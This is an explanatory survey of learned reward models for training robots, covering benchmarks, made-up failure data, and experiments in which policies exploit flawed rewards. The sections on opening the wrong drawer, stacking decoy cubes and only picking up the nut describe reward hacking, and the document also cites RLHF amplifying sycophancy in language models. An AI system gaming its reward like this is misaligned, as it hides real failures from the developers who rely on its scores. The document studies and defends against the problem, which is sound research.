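A vision-language model normally answers in words, so the developer needs a way to turn its answer into a reward. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, gives the model ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras, and asks whether the robot completed the task. A program then compares the network's internal scores for the answers "true" and "false", z₁ and z₀:

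P(success) = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₀/T))

The formula leaves out a fixed correction to each score. Chen set T to 0.9 so that the probabilities would match how often robots succeeded in validation videos. If z₁ exceeds z₀ by 2, the probability of success is 0.90.

*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026), a set of NVIDIA models for labelling robot videos, applies the same method to grades. It averages the grades 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model gives grades 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 3.7, which becomes 0.675 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

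A success probability is useful for ending an attempt, counting successes or removing failed rollouts from a training set, but it doesn't show which of two failures came closer to succeeding. A progress score does, provided that a score of 0.6 means about the same amount of progress in every rollout. A third kind of model compares two rollouts or two moments of one rollout. It doesn't need a common scale, but like a person's comparison, it doesn't show how good either one is on its own.

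Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained the same vision-language model separately to give progress scores, success judgments and comparisons, and used each version to improve a policy on simulated tasks. The policy's success rate rose from 55.6 percent to 58.9 percent with progress scores, 57.0 percent with success judgments, 56.6 percent with comparisons, and 60.7 percent with the simulator's own reward. Adding the three learned scores gave 55.3 percent. They trained one policy per reward, and repeated evaluations of a policy typically varied by one to three points, so the ranking of the three learned rewards is uncertain. Comparisons were much slower than progress scores, taking about 7 seconds rather than 0.36, because the model first wrote a short explanation. Even 0.36 seconds is slow for a moving robot, so they requested a score every ten steps and reused it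 in between.

The progress scores helped more when Wu and colleagues used them to decide which of 60 recorded rollouts a real robot should imitate. Success rates rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. When the original vision-language model scored the same rollouts, success rates rose on two tasks and fell on the other two.

Using a reward model to select rollouts is easier than training a policy against it because, as Liang and colleagues point out, selection only requires ranking the candidates correctly.

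### RoboReward and its made-up failures

*RoboReward* uses a five-level grade for the end of a rollout. Its researchers chose this after training one vision-language model to predict three kinds of reward in simulation: success or failure, continuous progress, and progress in five levels. Policies trained on either kind of predicted progress improved almost as fast as policies trained on the true reward. Predicted success worked much less well. People find five levels easier to apply consistently than a continuous scale, so the researchers kept those:

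1. Nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
3. There is good progress, but the result violates a major requirement or several requirements.
4. The result is nearly right and misses one minor requirement.
5. The result meets every requirement.

The main difficulty was finding failures to learn from. The largest public collection of robot videos, Open X-Embodiment, supplied only successful demonstrations, and a model could fit those by giving every video a 5. The researchers therefore created examples of failure from the successful demonstrations in two ways.

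The first way keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video should get a 5 for that instruction. For "place pepper in the shelf", the same video shows only partial progress, because the robot handled the pepper. For "clean the pot on the stove", it shows none. Language models wrote the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejected examples whose grade didn't fit the video. The second way keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so the robot appears to stop partway.

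The researchers added rollouts from RoboArena, where people grade real robot policies, including their natural failures. This gave about 45,000 training examples. A person checked each of the benchmark's 2,831 examples, whose original tasks didn't appear in the training set. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. "4B" and "8B" are model sizes, in billions of adjustable numbers.

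| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward 8B started | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| RoboReward 4B, no shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| RoboReward 4B, no made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

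RoboReward 8B did better than much larger models, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics. Training without the made-up failures raised the smaller model's error from 0.845 to 1.450.

The last column weakens this result, because the made-up failures made no difference on RoboArena, the only part of the benchmark with failures from real policies. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 examples but has little effect on the overall figure, which gives equal weight to each of more than 20 source datasets. The failures in all the other datasets come from the same procedure as the training failures, so much of the improvement from 1.450 to 0.845 may only reflect the model learning to recognise the kind of failures it was trained on. RoboArena also uses a single type of robot, so the benchmark can't show whether made-up failures help with natural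 failures on other robots.

Training a real robot of a different type gives some evidence that the model works on that type. An arm practised two tasks that weren't in the training data, starting from a policy that could rarely do either. The table gives its success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
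| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, chance could explain the gap between RoboReward and the person on either task, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the first task.

In simulation, policies also learned better from more accurate reward models, with a correlation of 0.83. But most of those reward models were the same network at different stages of training, so the correlation is weaker evidence for choosing between models with different designs. When Wu and colleagues trained policies with several published reward models, the policy trained with RoboReward 8B ended at 53.4 percent, slightly below its starting point, and the one trained with Robometer reached 57.4 percent. They asked for a score every ten steps, whereas RoboReward was trained to score finished rollouts.

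### Robometer and comparisons between rollouts

A failed rollout is hard to label with progress scores. If the robot lifts a cup, drops it and lifts it again, somebody has to decide what score each moment should get. It is much easier to say that a successful rollout is better than this one. *Robometer* uses such comparisons to learn from failures that have no progress labels. Its training set contains more than a million rollouts from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people.

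For successful demonstrations, the model learns to predict a progress score after each frame. The correct score for frame t of T is simply t/T, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. The model also learns to say which of two videos better carries out an instruction. These pairs come from three sources:

- a success and a failure at the same task, or two rollouts with different grades
- videos of two different tasks, where only one matches the instruction
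- a demonstration and a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work

Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. A third output predicts success. All three outputs share one network, so training on comparisons can also improve the progress scores.

The researchers tested this with Kendall's τ, the share of rollout pairs that a model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. On robots and scenes outside the training data, a version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed rollouts raised it to 0.64. Without ties, 0.31 means that the model orders about 66 percent of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82 percent. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on the same data as RoboReward, so its advantage comes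 partly from the method and partly from the larger dataset.

A real robot improved from 20 to 85 percent success on a simple task in under 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, compared with 55 percent for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, its success rate rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer and stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward.

### Robo-Dopamine and progress in steps

*Robo-Dopamine* estimates how much progress the robot made or lost on a task between two moments. Its model takes as input images from several cameras, showing the start, the goal, and the two moments being compared. People divided the training videos into steps, and each step counts for the same share of the task, so a one-second insertion can count as much as a ten-second reach.

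The model doesn't predict the plain difference in progress, because adding up many slightly wrong differences could give a total above 1 or below 0. It predicts a "hop" H. If Φ is progress from 0 to 1, then

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) when the robot moves forward

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before when it moves back

Going from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining distance, so H is 0.5. Falling from 0.4 to 0.2 loses half of what the robot had achieved, so H is −0.5. The total stays between 0 and 1 no matter how many hops a program chains together.

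Errors can still build up along the chain, so the program averages this estimate with two others, one measured directly from the start and one from the goal. The start and goal estimates tend to disagree when the robot is in a situation unlike the training data. When they do, an optional check keeps the progress score close to its previous value.

The researchers adapted the model to a new task with a single demonstration, then used it to raise a policy's success rate from almost zero to 95 percent in about 150 rollouts, or an hour of robot time. Unlike RoboReward and Robometer, the method needs a demonstration and a goal image for each new task.

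*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds earlier frames to the model's input because moments that look alike can differ in progress. It also gives failures negative progress. Software edits images from successful rollouts to show an empty gripper, the wrong object, or a hand that fails to let go. An image from 60 percent of the way through a successful rollout is labeled 0.6, and its edited version is labeled −0.6. A robot that goes through the right motions with an empty gripper should then lose more reward the further it gets. With this model's rewards, a real robot completed 71 of 80 insertions.

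### Whether newer models do better

RoboReward no longer leads its own benchmark. Leng and colleagues report an error of 0.400 for their Flora-Rewarder, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on outcome grades, step-by-step quality labels and scoring rubrics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an error of 0.554 without being trained specifically for the benchmark. Five other recent general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had errors between 0.68 and 0.88, so a newer, more capable general model doesn't necessarily do well on this benchmark.

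The order changes when the task is to rank rollouts. On Robometer's test set, GPT-6 Astra had a τ of 0.82 and Flora-Rewarder 0.72, while the other five general models scored between 0.49 and 0.64.

Flora-Rewarder was better than Astra at finding when something went wrong. On NVIDIA's own test of 40 rollouts with two-armed robots, it identified 53 percent of the half-second steps that people had labelled as failures. Astra identified none, and the best of the other models identified 12 percent. But Flora-Rewarder also labelled about 11 percent of normal steps as failures. If a rollout had 20 failed steps and 980 normal ones, it would find about 11 of the failures and raise about 108 false alarms.

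Training on robot videos doesn't always help with unfamiliar robots. Chen's RoboJev detected success with 95 percent accuracy (averaged over successes and failures) on the type of robot it had trained on, compared with 88 percent for the vision-language model it started from. On robots and laboratories outside its robot training data, its accuracy fell to 78 percent, slightly below the original model's 79 percent. Its probabilities were also less reliable there, with an average error of 15 percentage points instead of 3.

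Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of learned policies across 52 tasks and five robots. For each task, they checked whether the video with the highest final score was the one in which the robot made the most progress. Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6.1 Sol were right at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. RoboReward and Robometer were also good at filtering videos. Full successes were about twice as common in the tenth of videos that each model scored highest as in the whole set.

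### Progress and elapsed time

Robometer's label t/T assumes that a robot makes progress at a constant rate. If the robot pauses for 5 seconds of a 20-second demonstration, the label still rises by 0.25 during the pause. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of progress rewards that many methods share this assumption, although real progress often comes in jumps separated by long periods of careful alignment.

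Value-order correlation, a common test, has the same weakness. It measures whether scores rise over the course of successful videos, so a program that ignored the video and reported the elapsed time would get a perfect result. The test also barely registered an improvement in Robometer's own experiments, where adding comparisons and failed rollouts raised τ from 0.31 to 0.64 but value-order correlation only from 0.93 to 0.94.

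For a better test, Liang and colleagues had people mark when the robot met each requirement of the task and when it stopped meeting one, for example by dropping an object. They then checked, second by second, whether each model's score moved in the right direction.

| Model (one camera) | Rises it recognised | Falls it recognised | Share of its reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 26% | 4% | 21% |
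| Robometer 4B | 87% | 26% | 18% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B | 59% | 52% | 16% |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 75% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two moments at a time | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole sequence | 60% | 24% | 74% |

RoboReward did badly partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. The other models either missed most falls or reported many that hadn't happened. About 90 percent of the changes in the test were rises, so always answering "rising" would have been more accurate overall than any of the models.

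In one of the videos, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf after about 20 seconds. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores for this video. Five models lowered the robot's score when the shelf fell, and two ended with a higher score than before it fell.

Running videos backwards is an imperfect way to show setbacks. A reversed video of a robot placing a cup shows the gripper carefully picking the cup up again, whereas in a real setback the cup usually falls.

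*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step of a task separately instead of scoring overall progress. A language model divides the task into steps and writes a reward formula for each one, using positions stored in a simulator. A vision-language model only checks whether the current step is finished, and when it is, the program switches to the next formula. Policies trained from scratch on 75 simulated tasks succeeded 49 percent of the time with this method, compared with 4 to 12 percent with progress scores from five published models, including Robometer and RoboReward.

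This comparison favours RoboStep, because its formulas use exact positions from the simulator while the other models receive only images. In a separate experiment on a subset of the tasks, policies succeeded 40 percent of the time even with all the formulas active at once and no step tracking, so the formulas probably account for much of the difference. Tracking the steps and giving the policy the current step raised success to 68 percent.

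### Force, slip and hidden contact

Suppose a hundred lifts of the cardboard box look identical on video, but only 70 of the grips would hold if the box were shaken. A video model can at best give each grip a 70 percent chance of holding. A policy trained on this score gets no more reward for a firm grip than for a weak one.

*Robometer* acknowledges that its model has no direct information about contact forces, grasp stability or how much an object gives way, so it may miss a failure until the failure becomes visible. Zhang and colleagues' survey adds that sparse frames and broad stages can hide even visible signs of unstable grasps and early contact failures. It is unclear how often these errors occur. Liang and colleagues compare a dozen other benchmarks with their own, and none of them lists grip force or stability as something it measures.

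The evidence is better for contact that the camera fails to show. Liang and colleagues labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task, and more than a third did not. Nearly every model was worse at following progress from these views than from a clear view of the same rollout. None could indicate that a view showed too little to judge. Most of the models that compared two moments indicated progress even when the view showed nothing of the task.

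People also can't always tell from a video whether a robot succeeded, but they can decline to answer. Chen had someone label 200 videos from public robot datasets, and the person couldn't judge 65 of them. Chen left those 65 out of the accuracy figures, so the figures cover only videos with a clear outcome.

More cameras solve part of the problem. With the extra views, Robo-Dopamine 2.0's smaller model recognised 73 percent of rises, up from 59 percent, and 57 percent of falls, up from 52 percent.

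Zhang and colleagues recommend adding force, touch and joint readings to progress models, but few researchers have done so. Liang and colleagues mention one method, TaRL, that estimates progress from maps of touch, but it doesn't build on a pretrained vision-language model. Nakahara and colleagues built a detector that uses joint angles, touch, sound and video to judge whether a hand is holding something. Their results show that such signals help, though the detector was made for one hand and only this task. A general model would be harder to build because touch sensors differ from hand to hand, while cameras give similar images on every robot.

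### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

RoboReward's grades measure how well the final scene matches the instruction. If a robot told to "put the mug on the shelf" breaks a glass on the way but still gets the mug there, the rubric doesn't account for the broken glass. *Robometer* notes that its model didn't learn to predict dangerous states either, and suggests adding a separate output for safety.

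Liang and colleagues cite a real-robot study by Tian and coworkers in which learned reward models over-rewarded behaviour that people rejected as unsafe or only superficially like the task. Their own tests found a similar weakness when a robot handled an object well but put it in the wrong place. General vision-language models often lowered their scores after a robot dropped something, but were barely more likely to do so after a wrong placement than at any other time. Models trained on robot videos did somewhat better, though none recognised more than half of the wrong placements. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like success to a model that doesn't check it against the instruction. Models also make serious errors when grading finished rollouts. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) shows a rollout that should have been graded 1, but RoboReward's two models gave it 4 and 5.

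Leng and colleagues offer two ways to account for what happens during a task. Flora-Rewarder can label each half-second of video as normal, poor or failed, and a destructive event counts as a failure even if the robot later completes the task. Judging each moment requires the footage that follows it, so the model is meant for labelling recorded rollouts.

A user can also write a rubric that divides the total score among several requirements. A rubric for the cardboard box could reserve a third of the score for undamaged cardboard, though the video would still have to show the side that the fingers crushed. On 40 rollouts that people had graded with such rubrics, Flora-Rewarder's scores were off by 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-6 Astra's by 0.036.

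## What happens when a robot is trained against a learned reward

A benchmark measures how well a reward model scores a fixed set of rollouts. During training, the policy produces more of whatever scored high, so scoring mistakes that were rare in the benchmark can become common.

*RoboReward* reported a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it in simulation. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) found a much weaker link when a real robot arm was trained. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, the robot's success rate correlated at 0.40 with how well the reward model ranked recorded rollouts, and at 0.24 with how well it detected success. With so few combinations, both figures could be due to chance.

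In one task, stacking cups, training with Robometer cut the success rate from 45 to 5 percent. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer could give such a scene a progress score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved. The reward also included a person's label of whether each attempt succeeded, but this didn't prevent the decline.

### Low error and high regret

*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with low error can still lead to a policy with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible true return and the policy's true return. A small enough error guarantees low regret, but how small it has to be depends on which rollouts the data contain.

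Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attempts to lift the cardboard box: 500 firm, upright grips with a true reward of 1, and 490 drops and 10 tilted grips with a true reward of 0. A reward model gives the upright grips 0.95, the drops 0 and the tilted grips 1. Its average error is only 0.035, but a policy that maximises the predicted reward will tilt the box every time and get a true reward of 0, when a firm, upright grip would have got 1.

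If every kind of rollout makes up at least a share q of the test set, and the average error is ε, then the average error on any one kind is at most ε/q. The regret is at most 2ε/q, because the model may underrate the best kind by up to ε/q and overrate the kind the policy chooses by up to the same amount. In the example, q is 0.01, so keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.0005, a seventieth of the actual error. The average error gives no guarantee for a kind of rollout that is missing from the test set.

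In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues observed this kind of drift in experiments. When a learned reward depended on the wrong features, training moved the policy away from the reward model's training data, towards behaviour with high predicted reward but low true reward.

Learned rewards can also mistake failures for successes on a real robot. *Robometer* reports that during one training run, RoboReward scored 45 failed attempts as successes and recognised only 6 real successes. It often gave the top grade when the robot handled the wrong object. On the same task, Robometer recognised 18 real successes and scored no failed attempts as successes, but it made the same kind of mistake as RoboReward on another task.

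### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. (This is not the Luo team that taught robots to insert memory cards.) Success meant opening the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened it more than 20 millimetres further and didn't complete the task.

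The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2 percent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1 percent of the time. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In the main experiment, the reward for an attempt was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight video frames. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer was open. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

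| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

In all five runs that used Robometer's success probability as the reward, the robot succeeded more often but also chose the wrong drawer more often. In the runs rewarded for true task completion, only success clearly rose. Wrong-drawer failures changed by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

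Robometer's published recipe penalizes the robot for every time step, adds a progress score, and ends the attempt when the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment, 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73 percent of real successes. The failures also passed it earlier, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 for the successes, so opening the wrong drawer reduced the robot's total time penalty.

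Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot with a matching cabinet. They tested three policies per reward, with 40 trials each.

| Policy | Success in 120 trials | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups' failure rates differed by 14.2 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. All the training took place in simulation. The trials show that the bad habit carried over to a real robot, but not whether training on a real robot would produce it.

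Whether the Robometer policies are better than the starting policy depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If only success matters, they are clearly better. If each success earns one point and each wrong drawer loses one, the starting policy in simulation scores 3.1 points per hundred attempts (17.2 − 14.1) and the Robometer policies score 2.4 (27.4 − 25.0). Training on true completion would give 15.4.

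### Why accuracy and rising success looked reassuring

A developer would normally check that the reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

Its AUC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, meaning that a random success scored higher than a random failure 85 percent of the time. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. In most of the other 352, the robot made little progress. Robometer's AUC was 0.914 for successes against these other failures and 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures, which is close to guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average:

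(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

If Robometer had been unable to distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one at all, the overall AUC would still have been 0.844.

Luo and colleagues scored the same images again with different instructions to find out what Robometer's scores depended on. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and attempts that had opened the top drawer without completing the original task averaged 0.60. So the scores reflected whether the instruction was to open a drawer, but not which drawer it named. RoboReward-8B had the same problem.

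Training raised the success rate by turning other kinds of failure into successes, but it also turned some into wrong-drawer failures. The researchers found this by comparing attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training, using a second starting policy that had already trained against learned rewards. Over five runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. A graph of the success rate would show the improvement but not the 189 failures that became wrong-drawer failures.

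### How training reweights rollouts

A standard formula explains why both outcomes grew. Many training methods try to increase reward without moving the policy too far from its starting point. A common way to do this is to maximise

E[r(τ)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, and r(τ) is the learned reward for a rollout τ. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's rollouts. It is zero when the policies are the same and grows as they become more different. A large β keeps the new policy close to the starting policy.

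The best policy under this objective is

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(τ), which gives β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives this result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof for whole sequences of states.

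So training multiplies each rollout's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for the starting policy's successes, 0.61 for its wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for its other failures. Suppose every rollout gets the average score for its type and 1/β is 2.

| Outcome | Starting rate | Average score | Rate × exp(2 × score) | New rate |
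|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow at the expense of the other failures, even though successes have the highest average score.

When 1/β is small, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, and the new rate of an outcome c is approximately

p(c) = p₀(c) × (1 + (average score of c − average score of all rollouts)/β)

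An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, which is 0.32 here. Wrong-drawer failures score far above that. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same condition to predict when training makes a language model more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs.

The formula also shows why learning can be slow even with an accurate reward model. If the model ranks all rollouts correctly but gives them nearly the same score, the rates hardly change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for language models: the true reward rises slowly when the starting policy's outputs get similar scores, however accurate the reward model is.

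The formula is only an approximation for the drawer experiments, which limited the size of each policy update instead of using this exact penalty. Luo and colleagues applied it to the individual scores, choosing β to match the reward gained in training, and it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures. The actual increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can't account for new behaviour created by training, because it only reweights behaviour that the starting policy already shows.

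### When more training reduces success

Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most. The second starting policy succeeded 23.0 percent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 16.6 percent of the time. Robometer gave its wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.70, its successes 0.63 and its other failures about 0.13. If every rollout again gets the average score for its type, the formula gives these rates:

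| 1/β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 20 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 50 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

Success rises at first because there are many low-scoring failures to replace. Once they are gone, wrong-drawer failures can become more common only by replacing successes. Success can fall even if wrong-drawer failures don't score higher than successes on average, as long as they get most of the very highest scores. They made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts in the experiments with this starting policy.

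Luo and colleagues observed the decline in a more restricted setup, where the policy turns random noise into movements and training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one run with Robometer's rewards, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53. With true completion as the reward, the same method reached 54 and 58 successes. Across 26 restricted experiments on two tasks, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with the changes in success.

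*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the same rise and fall is common when a program optimises an imperfect reward, and works out when to stop training before the true reward can fall. It also notes that stopping early may mean missing out on some true reward. In the drawer task, stopping early wouldn't have prevented the increase in wrong-drawer failures. With the second starting policy, after 10 rounds average wrong-drawer failures had already risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1, and both kept rising until the end.

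### A check before training

Because the formula uses only the starting policy's rollouts, a developer can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy, for instance 512 times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace.

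This took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The labels can come from a simulator or from a person watching the videos.

The last step requires knowing which attempts the wrong-object failures would replace. In the drawer task, they would replace all of them. A second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block next to a decoy cube, but there the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target. Robometer also gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions.

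Luo and colleagues predicted that training with Robometer would increase wrong-object stacks only when a decoy of nearly the same colour was in the favoured position. In that arrangement, Robometer's scores averaged 0.67 for wrong-object stacks and 0.55 for correct ones, and training with it raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 percent. Training on true success eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the cubes, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52 and correct ones 0.73, and training with Robometer eliminated the wrong-object stacks too. Comparing the wrong-object average with the average for all attempts, 0.34, would have wrongly predicted an increase. The researchers' prediction also held in a third arrangement, which mixed decoys of two colours.

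The prediction was right in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. They also used Robometer to score videos of the starting policy's 120 trials on the physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, successes 0.34 and all trials 0.10, so Robometer would have failed the check there too.

But somebody has to name the type of failure in advance. If nobody thinks of a crushed box as a separate outcome, crushed boxes will be counted as successes and the check won't detect them. The main studies also cover only two simulated tasks, both with the same type of failure.

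### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

When a reward fails the check, gentler training only slows the problem. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scored. After each attempt, their program restored the simulator's saved states, returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place, and rendered the eight frames again. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer where it had started, so Robometer gave a low progress score. This method requires no labels or new reward model.

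| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of the attempts they replace | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, original images | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, original images | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered images | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

The success rate rose by 14.1 percentage points in the drawer task, about as much as when the reward was true task completion, and from 19 to 82 percent in the stacking task. On the physical robot, the policies trained with re-rendered images succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of 120 trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the original policies.

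Giving no reward whenever another object moved didn't work for the drawers. Of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts, 85 had moved another drawer by more than a millimetre, and training with this rule cut successes to 25. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" wouldn't have worked either, because it ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

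Re-rendering needs the simulator's record of where everything was, so it can't be used to score attempts on a physical robot. It also hides some real damage. If the robot knocks over a glass while fetching a mug, the program puts the glass back before the reward model scores the scene. And re-rendering wouldn't help with a crushed box, because the box is the object named in the instruction.

### Rewriting the instruction

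In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task. The only reward was a general vision-language model's yes-or-no answer to whether the robot had completed the task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The model often classified the task as complete when the robot had only picked up the nut, so the robot could collect the reward without finishing the task.

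Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training. It uses three demonstrations in simulation and ten on a real robot. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive moments, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second vision-language model looks at examples that the first model judged wrongly and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new version if it improves

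(share of unfinished clips judged unfinished) + 0.01 × (share of successful clips judged successful)

Because the weight is small, a false positive lowers the score much more than a missed success does. An instruction that makes the model answer "no" every time therefore scores 1.00, while a perfect one scores only 1.01. The search can get stuck on a useless instruction like this, so the researchers repeated the search ten times and kept the best result.

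This method produced the can-placing prompt mentioned earlier, which eliminated false positives on the demonstration clips but missed almost a third of the successes. The new instructions often described visible details, such as a mug being "fully under the coffee machine". Some were literally false, including one that called a blue stick red, apparently because that matched how the model interpreted the image.

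On four simulated tasks, policies trained with the rewritten instructions succeeded more often than those trained with the original ones, by up to 40 percentage points. A real robot was also trained to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate, averaged over three training runs, was 20 points higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and similar to the rate with a hand-written success rule.

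The method targets false positives in unfinished attempts. All its negative examples come from the earlier parts of successful demonstrations, so they don't include a robot opening the wrong drawer or holding its hand between the camera and the object. A perfect score on the clips is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward would reject those failures.

### How well other defences work on robots

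Some of the best direct evidence supports showing a reward model more failures. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues adapted the reward model Robometer using recorded failures from four sources: people guiding the robot arm by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of people, and simulation. They then trained a real robot on three tasks, with 20 test trials per task. Average success was 40 percent with the original Robometer and between 60 and 73 percent with the adapted versions. Hand-guided failures gave the highest average, but the sources that took less work to collect came close.

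Adapting the reward model to ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved its scores on recorded rollouts, but using 20 made them worse than with no adaptation. Training also lasted longer with more data, so it isn't clear whether the extra data or the longer training caused the decline. The simulated failures included missed grips and objects released too early, but not actions on the wrong object, which Luo and colleagues recommend adding to the training data.

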